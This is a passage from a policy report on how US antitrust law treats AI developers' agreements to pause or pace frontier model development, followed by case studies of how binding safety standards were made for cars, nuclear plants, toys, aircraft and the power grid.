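Alaga and Schuett proposed four versions of a scheme in which developers stop work after a model fails a test for dangerous capabilities. Felstead finds that the antitrust risk depends on how developers commit to pausing.

| Version | What developers commit to | Antitrust risk |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary pausing | Nothing, though they face public pressure to stop | Low, because there is no agreement |
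| Pausing agreement | A contract with one another to test, report failures and stop | High, with a real chance of per se condemnation |
| Mutual auditor | Separate contracts with one auditor, which tells them all when to stop | Lower than a direct agreement, but still substantial |
| Pausing requirement | Nothing to one another, because the law requires them to stop | None for obeying the law |

The auditor version has much the same effect on output as a direct agreement between developers, because when one firm's model fails, the others have to stop too. No developer signs a contract with a rival, but courts can infer an agreement among firms that deal only with a common intermediary. In 2000 a federal appeals court upheld a finding against Toys "R" Us, which had persuaded toy makers to withhold products from discount warehouses, each on the understanding that its competitors would do the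 same. AI developers would presumably sign up with an auditor on the same understanding, since none wants to stop alone.

The auditor's independence gives the developers a better argument for the rule of reason, especially if the auditor applies objective tests and has no discretion. It doesn't guarantee they would win.

Felstead points out that a pause works only if firms have clear promises, notice of each other's failures, a means of verification and consequences for cheating, and that a plaintiff could use each of these to prove the existence and terms of an unlawful agreement. A loose understanding is easier to defend in court, but gives each firm little reason to trust that its rivals will stop. In the harsher version of the race, a firm gains by cutting corners even if it trusts its rivals, so a pause needs penalties. Writing those penalties into a private contract would leave very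 little doubt that the firms had agreed.

### When obeying is not conspiring

Felstead's main argument about public rules is that a company following a binding legal mandate is not conspiring with its competitors. The Supreme Court's decision in *Fisher v. City of Berkeley* (1986) supports this. Landlords in Berkeley, California, all charged rents below a ceiling set by the city. If they had agreed on the ceiling themselves, it would have been price-fixing. The Court found no agreement, because the city had imposed the ceiling and the landlords had to obey it.

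It matters that a public authority chose the limit. In *Midcal* (1980), California required wine producers to file their resale prices with the state and forbade wholesalers to sell below them. The Supreme Court struck the system down even though state law required it, because private companies chose the prices and the state enforced them without checking whether they were reasonable.

A state that wants to shield private restraints from federal antitrust law must clearly adopt the policy and actively supervise it. In 2015 the Supreme Court applied this requirement to North Carolina's dental board, a body controlled by practising dentists that had told non-dentists to stop whitening teeth. A state AI board run by employees of the large laboratories could face the same requirement. Congress has more freedom because it can write an exemption into a federal statute. If it wanted firms to choose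 the pace themselves, it would be wise to state the exemption explicitly, since courts are reluctant to infer one.

Official encouragement doesn't have the same effect as a legal command. In *Socony-Vacuum* (1940), oil companies accused of propping up petrol prices argued that federal officials had known of and approved their programme. The Supreme Court held that this gave them no immunity. In September 2026, AI executives signed a voluntary accord at the White House. According to Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026), the signatories agreed to meet regularly and establish safety standards. The president's support won't protect them either if a meeting about safety turns into an agreement on release dates.

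### What stays exposed under a mandate

Felstead does not discuss the agreements that firms might still make once a law is in force. Suppose Congress requires 60 days of testing before any frontier model goes on sale. A developer would be safe from a section 1 claim for waiting 60 days, but several kinds of agreement about those 60 days would still be risky.

If the developers agreed to wait 120 days, 60 more than the statute requires, their agreement would face the same questions as if there were no statute. The firms might even be worse off in court, because a judge could reason that Congress had already decided how much delay safety required. They would have a better chance if they agreed on extra tests and left each firm free to release its model as soon as it passed.

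Firms could also agree not to test for longer than the required 60 days, or not to advertise that they had. They would all still meet the testing requirement, but they would no longer be competing to offer a safer product. US and European authorities have both accused carmakers of this kind of agreement over emissions technology. It may be the worst kind for AI safety, because it turns the legal minimum into a maximum.

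A law that requires tests before release still leaves each company to decide when to submit its model. If the leading developers agreed to submit nothing until January, they would be restricting output, even if they then ran the tests faithfully. They would also be restricting output if they agreed on when to start a large training run, unless the law set the date.

The statute might also be vague. If it requires "adequate" testing, companies will want to know what others think is adequate. They could ask an open standards body to write a test protocol, and a court would probably judge that arrangement under the rule of reason. A private understanding among the largest firms to interpret "adequate" as whatever testing costs least would be much harder to defend. A precise rule from the regulator leaves less to interpret, so rivals have fewer reasons to meet.

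### Asking for a rule together

Competitors may generally lobby together for a law, even one that would hurt other competitors. The rule comes from *Noerr* (1961), in which truckers sued a group of railroads over a publicity campaign for laws that would restrict trucking. The Supreme Court held that the Sherman Act did not apply to the campaign, even though the railroads wanted to damage the truckers' business, because people must be able to tell their government what they want. The rule does not protect shams, such as a series of baseless lawsuits that a company files only to burden a rival.

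OpenAI and Anthropic could therefore jointly draft a bill requiring every developer to slow down, and argue for it before Congress. That protection would not cover an agreement between them to follow the bill's limits before it passed.

The protection for lobbying is also weaker in a private standards body. The steel companies in *Allied Tube* argued that they had been lobbying governments, because so many governments adopted the electrical code. The Court disagreed because the association's members included firms with an economic interest in the vote and no public official had made the decision. If regulators copy privately drafted AI standards into law, a developer that rigs the drafting committee could face an antitrust claim even though the government adopted the final rule.

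### Guidance from the agencies

From 2000, federal guidelines set out how the Justice Department and the FTC would judge collaborations between competitors, including "safety zones" for arrangements that were very unlikely to do harm. One zone covered collaborators with no more than 20% of a market between them. Another covered joint research when at least three other independent research efforts could compete with it. Neither would have suited the leading AI firms, because a safety agreement works best when every frontier developer joins, and both zones required substantial competition from outside the collaboration.

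The agencies withdrew the guidelines in December 2024, saying the guidelines relied on outdated policy statements and didn't reflect how the law had developed. Ferguson, then an FTC commissioner, voted against the withdrawal (Felstead, *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations*, 2026). By July 2026 the agencies were working on a replacement (U.S. Chamber of Commerce, *The Prompt*, 2026). Several respondents to their public inquiry asked them to protect joint safety work by AI laboratories.

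Stanley Woodward, who heads the Justice Department's antitrust division, made a more immediate offer in September. According to a legal analysis on Mondaq, he said anyone at a frontier laboratory with a concern "would get a meeting", and pointed to the 2014 cyber statement as a model. A laboratory could also use the department's business review procedure, in which officials say whether they currently intend to challenge a proposed arrangement. Felstead suspects that laboratories have avoided the procedure because officials may decline to answer, which would leave a company less certain and draw the department's attention to it.

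Even a favourable answer states only the department's present intention, which it can change, and private plaintiffs and state attorneys general can still sue. A judge in a private case might give the agencies' guidance some weight but need not follow it.

### Bills and existing statutes

Congress came closer to an antitrust exemption for AI companies in 2026 than the public dispute suggested. Gold (2026), in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*, reported that senators had secured a narrow exemption in the annual defence policy bill earlier that year, in an effort involving Republican Jim Banks and Democrat Adam Schiff. The exemption had not become law by the time of Amodei's essay.

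An exemption's scope depends on its wording. The Law Reform Institute's 2025 draft would protect companies that exchange "information or assistance" about the risks of frontier models. That would cover a warning about a dangerous capability, but it is quite unclear whether a promise to stop training counts as assistance. Felstead suggests a separate amendment to the 1993 research Act to allow pauses. Companies would have to link the pause to a specific danger, limit its length and adopt it through a transparent process open to review.

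An older statute, the Defense Production Act, already allows something similar. Under section 708, the president can authorise voluntary agreements among companies for national defence, and participants who follow an approved agreement gain a defence against antitrust claims. The attorney general must first find that no less anticompetitive arrangement would achieve the purpose. Because officials must approve and supervise the agreement, it is closer to a public rule than a private pact. It also needs the administration's support, and the current administration has called the industry's request for an exemption moat-digging.

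*November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats won majorities in both chambers of Congress in the November 2026 elections, and that many of them have promised to investigate technology companies. Schiff will be in the Senate majority, but his colleagues may not want to pass a new antitrust exemption that would help those companies.

### *Buist v. Anthropic*

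The four subscribers sued Anthropic and three of its rivals in federal court in northern California on 18 September 2026, on behalf of paying users nationwide. They want triple damages, a jury trial and an order against the alleged slowdown. CBS News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal* quotes their argument that the law does not let competitors "decide among themselves that competition is too dangerous", which is also the lesson of the engineers' case.

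The plaintiffs have no internal documents or confidential witnesses. According to Stan, they argue that Amodei's essay was an offer and his rivals' public replies were an acceptance. They also treat his request for a waiver as proof that the companies knew the legal risk. They don't claim that the safety fears are fake, and under the per se rule they wouldn't need to.

The plaintiffs' main difficulty will probably be *Twombly*, which requires them to allege facts that plausibly suggest an agreement. An executive who publicly praises a rival's idea has not necessarily promised to do anything. If each company later slowed down for its own reasons, such as a security incident, it would not have broken section 1. The subscribers would also have to show that the slowdown harmed them, for example because they paid the same price for models that improved more slowly. No court had certified a class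 as of 3 October (Levine 2026, *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Sued Over Alleged AI Slowdown*), so these questions were still untested in the case.

### Does legal uncertainty deter safety work?

Felstead argues that a company's lawyers may advise against a lawful project because defending it would take years and cost a great deal. He names no project that a laboratory dropped on legal advice. The agencies acknowledged, in the guidelines they later withdrew, that perceived hostility could deter useful collaborations. In 2024, Anthropic told the US government that it wanted guidance on which kinds of safety coordination the law allows. When Anthropic and OpenAI tested each other's models in 2025, they used only models already on the market. Felstead thinks fear of regulators may have been the reason, but that is a guess, since both companies also had trade secrets to protect.

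Several former and current officials think the fear is exaggerated. Jonathan Kanter, who led the Justice Department's antitrust division until late 2024, said legitimate work on safety and security needs no exemption because the law doesn't prohibit it. Miller, in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, also sees more room for joint safety work than the argument over a waiver suggests. The companies' behaviour gives this view some support. In March 2025, six large firms, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, announced an agreement to share information through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. OpenAI's safety work with Anthropic and Google also went ahead without a waiver.

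The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) surveyed a panel of antitrust experts that November. Most opposed a formal exemption, and the most common answer was that guidance would help. One expert instead wanted binding rules set in advance, arguing that developers had shown they lacked the incentive to prevent the risks on their own. Another warned that *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* may bar courts from weighing safety gains against harm to competition at all. The Chamber is a business lobby and did not report the experts' names or any numbers, so the survey is a rough guide to expert opinion.

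The two sides are partly talking about different conduct. Officials who say the law leaves room for cooperation mostly mean sharing threat data and testing, and there is little evidence that antitrust law deters firms from either. Clear guidance would still take little effort, and it might persuade cautious lawyers to let colleagues share unreleased models. A lawyer who advises against a pacing agreement, however, is probably reading the law correctly. Even if the Justice Department promised not to prosecute, another group of subscribers could sue.

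## How do mature safety regimes make technical standards?

A company that obeys a public standard is not conspiring with its rivals, but in older safety regimes, company engineers have often done much of the writing of these standards.

There are four common routes to a binding standard. An agency can write the rule with its own staff, or it can turn a private standard into law. A legislature can set broad safety aims and let standards bodies supply the details. Or a regulator can examine each new product before anyone may use it. The cases below, one for each route, come from cars, nuclear power, toys and aircraft.

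### The agency writes the rule: rear-view cameras

A reversing driver usually can't see a small child directly behind the car. In 2008 Congress passed a law named after Cameron Gulbransen, a two-year-old killed by a reversing vehicle. The law required the Department of Transportation to expand the area behind a vehicle that the driver must be able to see, and allowed the requirement to be met with mirrors, sensors, cameras or other technology. The department's National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) had three years to finish the rule.

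NHTSA first had to find out how many people reversing vehicles killed. Most of these accidents happen off public roads, which its usual crash databases don't cover, so it also used a separate system to record them. The agency's *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Rear Visibility* (2014) estimates that reversing vehicles kill 267 people a year in the United States and injure about 15,000. Vehicles light enough for the law to cover cause 210 of the deaths, and 39% of those 210 victims are under five.

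In March 2009 the agency published an early notice with more than 40 questions and no draft rule. One question was whether to regulate only the types of vehicle that seemed most dangerous. Carmakers generally preferred this, but the data didn't support it. Although accidents with pickup trucks and sport utility vehicles were more often fatal, every type of vehicle hit people roughly in proportion to its numbers on the road.

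The formal proposal followed in December 2010. It required that drivers be able to see an area 10 feet wide and 20 feet long, starting at the rear bumper. To test this, an inspector would place seven cylinders about the size of an 18-month-old child around the edge of the area and photograph the display from the driver's eye position.

NHTSA based the figure of 20 feet partly on 58 accidents that investigators had examined in detail. In 77% of them, the vehicle had travelled less than 20 feet before it hit the victim. A limit of 15 feet would have covered 63%, and 35 feet would have covered 93%. NHTSA also ran a computer simulation, with a million trials for each one-foot square behind the car, to see where a wandering child was most likely to be hit. The risk in a strip as wide as the car and 19 feet long was at least 40% of the risk right behind the bumper. The agency could therefore estimate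 roughly what it would gain or lose by choosing another distance, although the risk doesn't change sharply at 20 feet.

The agency then tested which devices helped by making an obstacle pop up behind the car while the participant was reversing. No driver without a visibility aid avoided it. Drivers who had only warning sensors mostly ignored the sound, or paused and then carried on. Cameras did better, and the agency estimated that they would prevent 28% to 33% of these accidents. Based on 210 deaths a year, cameras would save about 58 to 69 lives annually once every vehicle had one, which the agency expected by about 2054.

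Carmakers, parts suppliers, safety groups and about 150 individuals commented on the proposal. The agency wanted the camera image to appear within two seconds of the driver selecting reverse. Safety groups asked for one second or less, while carmakers said that many existing cameras took longer than two seconds just after the car started. The agency kept the two-second limit but changed the test to give the electronics time to start up first. It also dropped a requirement for screen brightness and gave carmakers more time to meet every requirement except the field of view. Competing manufacturers made these requests in public, where the victims' families could hear and answer them.

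NHTSA's backup camera rule failed an ordinary cost-benefit test. The agency expected 73% of new vehicles to have cameras by 2018 without the rule, so it counted only the effect on the other 27%. It estimated that equipping them would cost $546 million to $620 million a year and bring benefits worth $265 million to $396 million. The agency went ahead because Congress had ordered it to act and it had found no cheaper device that worked. It also argued that the figures left out the suffering of parents who run over their own children.

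The February 2011 deadline passed without a rule. According to the advocacy group Public Citizen, the administration notified Congress of delays four times, and a draft sat at the White House budget office for well over a year. Cameron's father and several safety groups sued. The campaign group KidsAndCars recounts in *how the rear visibility standard was won* that the department issued the rule on 31 March 2014, one day before an appeals court was due to hear the case. While the rule was pending, NHTSA decided to include cameras in the information it gives car buyers, but stressed that this was no substitute for a binding standard.

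Manufacturers had to equip 10% of the vehicles they made from May 2016, 40% from May 2017 and all of them from May 2018, ten years after the law passed. They certify their own vehicles, and the agency buys some to test and can order recalls. Anyone can petition for a change, but the agency normally has to repeat notice and comment to make one.

This is mostly a performance standard, since it doesn't say what kind of camera to use. But it does require an image, so even a car that reliably braked by itself for a child would have to provide one. NHTSA argued that the difference between performance and design standards is a matter of degree, because any test of performance rules out some designs.

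### The agency adopts a private standard: nuclear reactors

Private bodies have often already written the technical standard an agency needs. The National Technology Transfer and Advancement Act of 1995 requires federal agencies to use such standards instead of writing their own, unless doing so would be unlawful or impractical. The Act gives preference to consensus standards, which private bodies draft through committees of industry, public and other members. Under Circular A-119, from the White House Office of Management and Budget, a body's process is acceptable only if it is open to interested parties, balanced among them and fair, with a right of appeal. Consensus means general agreement, so a standard can pass even if a few members object.

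The agency makes the standard binding by citing a particular edition in its regulation, which is called incorporation by reference. The cited text then has the force of law even though the regulation doesn't reprint it. If the private body publishes a new edition, the old one remains the law until the agency amends its regulation. A private committee therefore can't change the law by itself, but the law can lag behind the latest edition of the standard.

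The boiler and pressure vessel code of the American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME) is older than nuclear power. Steam boilers exploded often in the 19th century, and in 1905 an explosion at a shoe factory in Brockton, Massachusetts, killed 58 people. ASME published its first code about ten years later. Engineers set the code's stress limits largely by pulling steel samples until they break, then dividing the breaking strength by a safety factor. For many ordinary pressure vessels, ASME lowered this factor from 4 to 3.5 in 1999, after decades of experience and improvements in steel and welding. A steel that breaks at 70,000 pounds per square inch could then carry 20,000 in service, up from 17,500, which allows a wall about an eighth thinner.

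The code has separate parts for nuclear plants, which cover building components and inspecting them later. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *American Society of Mechanical Engineers 2021-2022 Code Editions* (2024) made the 2021 edition binding through the regulation 10 CFR 50.55a. The regulator had been involved long before that, because its staff sit on the ASME committees and argue over drafts with people from the plants they regulate. The staff then discuss the changes with colleagues, and the agency's managers decide which to accept and on what conditions.

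The regulator can use these conditions to override ASME's decisions. ASME dropped a requirement for plant owners to send the regulator their analyses of certain flaws found during inspections. The regulator kept the requirement because it uses the analyses to track how flaws grow and how components age across the industry. ASME also decided that owners could regularly inspect only a quarter of certain reinforced welds once an inspection had found no cracking. The regulator still required them to inspect all of these welds, because the reinforcement relied partly on the original, crack-prone metal. It also refused to let inspectors accredit testing laboratories remotely.

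Private standards and public comments also influence the regulator's requirements. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission removed three of its conditions on testing motor-operated valves for plants using the 2022 edition of ASME's companion code on operation and maintenance, because ASME had written them into that edition. After a public comment, it stopped requiring plants to submit some calculations of how easily irradiated steel fractures, and told them which method to use instead. Since 1999 the agency's staff have had to identify and justify every part of a private standard that they don't adopt.

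The public had 75 days to comment on the proposed rule, but only three organisations did: a group of plant owners, the electricity industry's research institute and ASME itself. The subject is very technical, and the full set of documents cost about $9,000. ASME agreed to let people read them free online during the comment period. Anyone who wants to read the law afterwards may have to buy it or make an appointment at the regulator's library in Maryland.

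Plant owners carry out the inspections, independent inspectors check work under the code, and the regulator inspects the plants. A new edition of the code doesn't force an owner to rebuild a reactor, because the construction rules stay fixed from the date of the permit. Owners do have to update their inspection and testing programmes, which they used to do every ten years. A rule has since extended that period to two consecutive inspection intervals, according to NIST (2024), the federal standards institute.

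ASME publishes a new edition every two years, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission lags behind in approving them. Its *Approval of the 2023 Edition of the American Society of Mechanical Engineers* (2026) was still a proposal in February 2026, by which time a 2025 edition was due. To reduce the delay, the commission also approves code cases, which are alternatives that ASME issues between editions. Its *Approval of American Society of Mechanical Engineers Unconditioned Code Cases* (2025) used a faster procedure for uncontroversial ones, in which the commission skips the separate proposal and publishes a final rule that takes effect unless someone raises a significant objection.

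### Standards bodies fill in the law: magnets in toys

Until the 1980s, European countries tried to agree on detailed technical rules for each product and write them into legislation. Negotiations often took years. In 1985 they adopted a different method, in which the law states essential requirements, such as that a toy must not endanger a child who uses it in a foreseeable way. Private standards bodies then work out what this means for a rattle or a toy car. A regulation from 2012 sets out the current procedure:

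1. The European Commission drafts a request that says what the standard must cover and by when. A committee of member states votes on it.
2. One of three European standards bodies accepts or refuses. The best known is CEN, the European Committee for Standardization.
3. Experts, most of them from industry, write a draft. National standards bodies collect public comments and vote on the result.
4. The Commission assesses whether the standard meets the request and the law.
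5. If it does, the Commission publishes a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal.

Once published, the text is a harmonised standard. A manufacturer that meets it gets a presumption of conformity, which means authorities must assume the product satisfies the legal requirements the standard covers unless they can show otherwise. Manufacturers may use another method, but then they must prove that it meets the law. Member states and the European Parliament can object to a standard, and the Commission can withdraw the standard's reference.

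In the mid-2000s, small, powerful magnets began falling out of toys. A child who swallowed two could be severely injured when the magnets attracted each other through the walls of the bowel. European law already required toys to be safe, but the toy standard had no limit on magnets. In 2007 the Commission asked CEN to revise the standard. In 2008, while CEN was still working on the revision, the Commission required member states to make sure magnetic toys carried a warning.

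CEN's 2009 revision limited the flux index of any loose magnet small enough for a child to swallow. To find the index, a tester measures the magnetic field at the magnet's surface in kilogauss, squares it, and multiplies by the area of the pole in square millimetres. The result must be below 50. A magnet with a pole area of 10 square millimetres would pass with a field of 2 kilogauss, which gives an index of 40, but fail with a field of 3 kilogauss, which gives 90.

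An American private standard had used the same limit since 2007, and Congress made that standard mandatory for toys in 2008. Before either text could set a limit, doctors had to report the injuries and engineers had to agree on how to measure a magnet's strength.

A toymaker that follows the harmonised standards can declare for itself that a toy complies. If it departs from them, it must send a sample to an approved testing body. Following the standards is therefore legally voluntary but usually cheaper. National authorities also take toys from shops and test them.

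Europe's top court has gradually come to treat these private texts more like law. It ruled in 2016 that a harmonised standard forms part of EU law. In 2024, in a case mostly about toy standards, it ruled that there was an overriding public interest in disclosing the standards at issue. Standards bodies dislike disclosure because they pay for much of their work by selling copies.

The method depends on private bodies delivering a usable text on time. Several newer EU laws, including the AI Act, let the Commission write common specifications itself if they don't. This power matters more now that the European AI standards are late. Under the 2023 machinery regulation, the Commission must first request a standard, and can step in if the standards bodies refuse the request, miss the deadline or deliver a text that doesn't meet it.

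The Commission already writes specifications for some medical tests. An HIV test for screening blood, for example, must give a negative result for at least 99.5% of uninfected donors. Manufacturers must follow these specifications unless they can show that their own solution is at least as good. The Commission can set a figure like this because laboratories have large collections of blood samples whose true infection status they know.

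### The regulator approves each product: a new aircraft battery

An airline can't carry passengers in a new model of aircraft until a regulator has approved the design. In the United States, the FAA does this by issuing a type certificate. It first decides which rules apply, normally those in force when the manufacturer applied for the certificate. The manufacturer then proposes how to show that the design meets each rule, by calculation, laboratory test or flight test. The FAA reviews the evidence but lets authorised employees of the manufacturer do much of the checking, a practice that drew heavy criticism after two Boeing 737 MAX crashes.

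Some of the general rules rest on a long accident record. For example, a system failure that could destroy an airliner should happen no more than about once in a billion flight hours. Engineers derived this limit from past accidents, which suggested about one serious accident per million flight hours. Aircraft systems caused around a tenth of these, or one per 10 million hours. The engineers assumed that an airliner has about 100 possible catastrophic system failures, and divided the one in 10 million equally among them. They admitted that the figure of 100 was arbitrary.

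When a design has a novel feature that the existing rules don't adequately cover, the FAA writes special conditions for it. These must provide the same level of safety as the general rules, and they apply only to that design. The FAA usually publishes them for comment.

Boeing wanted to use large lithium-ion batteries in its 787. The existing battery rules dated mostly from the 1970s, when fires in nickel-cadmium batteries led the FAA to tighten them. The FAA acknowledged that it had little experience with lithium-ion batteries in airliners, and drew on problems that makers of phones and electric vehicles had reported. In 2007 it issued nine special conditions. One required the design to prevent a self-sustaining, uncontrolled rise in temperature or pressure. Boeing had to show through tests and analysis that the battery would meet the conditions.

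Boeing estimated that a battery on its 787 would emit smoke less than once in 10 million flight hours. In January 2013, when the whole fleet had flown less than 52,000 hours, two batteries failed within ten days. At Boeing's estimated rate, the chance of at least one failure by then was about one in 200. The FAA grounded the aircraft, although nobody had died, and in April approved a new design with a steel enclosure that vented smoke outside. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigated the first failure, found that Boeing hadn't designed for the worst effects of a short circuit inside a cell and that the FAA had missed this.

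RTCA, a private body in which manufacturers and regulators develop aviation standards, published tests for lithium batteries in 2008, a few months too late to be used in the special conditions. The FAA later used RTCA's work in its guidance. Special conditions often develop like this. The FAA writes similar ones for several aircraft, industry committees work out better tests, and the FAA may eventually amend the general rules. If a danger appears in aircraft already flying, the FAA can order owners to fix them without waiting for that process.

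### The routes side by side

| | Agency writes the rule | Agency adopts a private standard | Standards bodies fill in the law | Regulator approves each product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Case** | Rear-view cameras | ASME code in nuclear plants | Magnets in toys | Boeing 787 battery |
| **Who drafts** | Agency staff | ASME committees, including the regulator's staff | CEN experts, at the Commission's request | FAA staff, for special conditions |
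| **Who decides** | The agency, after public comment | The regulator, which can add conditions | National bodies vote, then the Commission accepts or refuses | The FAA |
| **Who checks** | Carmakers certify, and the agency tests some cars | Plant owners, independent inspectors and the regulator | Toymakers or testing bodies, then national authorities | Boeing and the FAA, before passengers fly |
| **How it changes** | A new rulemaking | A new edition, then a new rulemaking | A revised standard and a new reference | New conditions, repair orders or amended general rules |
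| **Evidence behind the limits** | Accident records, driver tests and a simulation | Material tests and decades of operation | Injury reports and an agreed measure of magnet strength | Older battery fires, other industries' experience and Boeing's tests |

### What remains of industry coordination

In the nuclear and toy cases, the binding standard began as organised work among people from competing firms. Public authorities changed the terms of that coordination without ending it. The nuclear regulator took part in the drafting, rejected provisions it thought unsafe and made the result compulsory for plants that might have preferred something weaker. Similarly, for the electricity grid, an industry-funded body drafts reliability standards and a federal commission approves them.

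Even the camera rule depended on industry work. Carmakers had already developed the cameras that the agency tested, and the final rule incorporated some outside publications by reference. But the agency chose the safety target and did its own experiments. This let it reject suppliers' claims that their sensors or mirrors were good enough, which would have been much harder without a laboratory.

These examples partly answer Gomez's objection to AI rules written by a few large companies. Companies routinely help write binding safety rules, so their involvement alone can't disqualify a rule. It matters more whether other people have the knowledge and money to take part. The three responses to the nuclear rule suggest that a formal right to comment is not enough to make that possible.

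The cases give less reason to expect that a regulator could soon set precise limits for frontier AI. The limits on cameras, steel and magnets all depended on something people could count or measure. AI regulators have far fewer accidents to study, and experts still disagree about which tests predict dangerous behaviour. Their position is closer to that of the FAA in 2007, which could describe the failure it wanted to prevent but had little experience to help it judge whether Boeing's design would prevent it. Special conditions let a regulator act at that stage, but it risks approving something that later fails.

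The four routes are also a poor model for a pacing agreement, because none of these standards limits how quickly a company may develop its next product. Aircraft certification comes closest, since a manufacturer has to wait for approval, but the manufacturer can design its next aircraft in the meantime.

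## How did binding standards and industry coordination compare where both were tried?

Carmakers, electricity companies, nuclear plant owners and chemical firms have all worked under both private safety arrangements and binding rules, so their records give some evidence on which does more for safety. That evidence is imperfect because governments usually stepped in after something had gone wrong, by which time the technology had often improved too. Also, only the chemical industry had many firms outside its private scheme to compare with members.

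### Car exhaust

By the mid-1950s researchers had traced much of the smog over Los Angeles to car exhaust. Few customers would pay extra for a device that mainly cleaned other people's air, so no carmaker wanted to bear the cost alone. The American companies pooled their research and in 1955 agreed to share patents on pollution controls for free. Time's *Autos* reported that the federal government had encouraged them to work together.

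In January 1969 the Justice Department sued General Motors, Ford, Chrysler, American Motors and their trade association, alleging that they had used this cooperation since 1953 to hold back pollution controls. The court opinion in vLex's *United States v. Automobile* describes the charge as a conspiracy to eliminate competition in researching, making and installing the equipment, and in buying patents from outsiders. The government said that in practice no company would fit a device until all were ready to.

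California law would require exhaust controls on new cars once state officials had approved at least two workable devices. In 1964 the carmakers said they could have controls ready for their 1967 models. That June the state approved four devices from outside suppliers, which made controls compulsory on 1966 models. The carmakers then met the earlier date with their own systems.

The companies settled in October 1969 without admitting anything or paying a fine. According to Environmental Law Reporter's *United States v. Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association of the United States, Inc* (1982), the settlement barred them from sharing confidential information about emission controls and from presenting joint positions to regulators on safety and emission standards. Environmental Law Reporter's *In re Multidistrict Vehicle Air Pollution* (1976) reports that further antitrust suits brought by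 22 states and others were dismissed. The U.S. District Court for the Central District of California's *Modified Final Judgment* (1982) was also entered by consent, without any finding of fact.

The government's allegation therefore never went to trial. Hovenkamp cites the case in his argument against agreements to restrain innovation, but the settlement is weak support because it shows only what the Justice Department was willing to allege and what the carmakers were willing to give up.

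Congress took a much blunter approach in the Clean Air Act of 1970, which required new cars to emit 90% less carbon monoxide and unburned fuel by the 1975 model year, and 90% less nitrogen oxide a year later. Congress based these limits on estimates of what healthy air required, without knowing how carmakers would meet them. American carmakers said they couldn't do it in time. In 1972 Honda, which had no part in the alleged agreement, showed an engine that met the 1975 limits.

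The deadlines slipped anyway. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) granted a one-year delay in 1973, after an appeals court found it had not properly justified refusing one. Its weaker interim limits were still strict enough that carmakers fitted most 1975 models with catalytic converters, which turn exhaust gases into less harmful ones. After more postponements, the original limits took effect in 1980 for unburned fuel and 1981 for carbon monoxide. Congress relaxed the nitrogen oxide limit, and the original figure did not start to apply until the 1994 models.

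The binding rule was about five years late for two pollutants and 18 years late for the third. Emissions still fell far more in a decade under the rule than the carmakers had managed in the 16 years covered by the lawsuit. But the settlement and the Act came only 14 months apart, so nobody can separate the effect of ending the alleged agreement from that of the legal limits. Engineers also knew much less about exhaust when the earlier period began, which makes the two periods harder to compare.

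### A pact to do only the minimum

In July 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW about €875 million for colluding on diesel exhaust while a binding standard was in force. Daimler also took part but avoided a fine of about €727 million because it had reported the others.

Diesel cars can remove nitrogen oxides by injecting a urea solution, sold as AdBlue, into the exhaust. Using more of it cleans the exhaust better, but the car then needs a bigger tank or more frequent refills. At technical meetings between 2009 and 2014, the German carmakers agreed on tank sizes, the distance a car should travel between refills and the average amount of solution it would use. They also assured one another that none of them would clean exhaust beyond the legal minimum, although they had the technology to do it. The case was separate from the scandal over Volkswagen's software for cheating emissions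 tests.

The Commission did not have to estimate how much extra pollution resulted, and there may not have been much. Buyers rarely choose a car for its low emissions, so the companies might have stopped at the legal limit without any agreement. But they evidently thought a rival might go further, or they would have had no reason to seek assurances. The Commission told them that some of their cooperation was acceptable, including a common design for the AdBlue filler neck.

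### The power grid

Electricity companies had a better reason to cooperate than carmakers did, because a failure on one company's lines can black out its neighbours. After a blackout hit about 30 million people in the north-eastern United States and Canada in 1965, the industry founded what became the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC). NERC wrote operating rules that companies followed voluntarily, under pressure from their peers.

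For decades most of these companies were local monopolies that could pass the cost of extra care on to their customers. In the 1990s many of them began to compete in wholesale markets, where such costs reduced their profits. NERC's advisers said in 1997 that voluntary rules would no longer be enough. NERC asked Congress to make the rules binding, but several bills to do so failed.

On 14 August 2003 FirstEnergy, an Ohio power company, lost several high-voltage lines after they sagged into trees it had not trimmed. Its alarm software had also failed, so its operators didn't realise how serious the problem was. The failure spread and cut off power to about 50 million people. A joint US-Canadian task force found that companies' violations of several of NERC's voluntary rules had contributed directly to the blackout. Its first recommendation was to make the rules mandatory, with penalties.

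Congress made reliability standards for the US power grid mandatory in 2005. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) still drafts the standards, and the industry still votes on them, but the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) must approve them before they become binding. FERC can reject a standard or order NERC to write one on a given subject, but it can't write the text itself. In 2007 it approved 83 of the 107 standards NERC had submitted, most of them adapted from the voluntary rules. Companies that violated them could be fined up to $1 million a day. In 2009 Florida Power & Light agreed to pay $25 million over a 2008 blackout.

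Much of the content of the grid standards stayed the same when they became binding, so the grid is the closest case here to a test of legal force alone. The effect is hard to measure. The region has not had a blackout as large as the one in 2003 since, but that blackout came 38 years after the one in 1965, so about 20 years without another is weak evidence that legal force helped.

A later failure in Texas is stronger evidence. Cold weather knocked out many power plants there in February 2011, and staff at FERC and NERC recommended that owners prepare their plants for winter. NERC responded with a voluntary guideline. In February 2021 a worse freeze cut power to more than 4.5 million homes and businesses, and the state counted 246 deaths from the storm. Investigators found that 81% of the freeze-related plant failures happened at temperatures above the plants' own stated design limits, so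 many owners had evidently not done what the guideline advised. FERC approved the first mandatory cold-weather standards that August. A binding rule might not have prevented the blackout, because the 2021 storm was longer and colder than the one in 2011 and Texas's electricity market gave owners little reward for preparing.

The 2005 law alone does not ensure that anyone notices a danger. After 2011, NERC could have proposed a binding cold-weather standard and FERC could have ordered one, but neither did so until people had died.

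### Nuclear power

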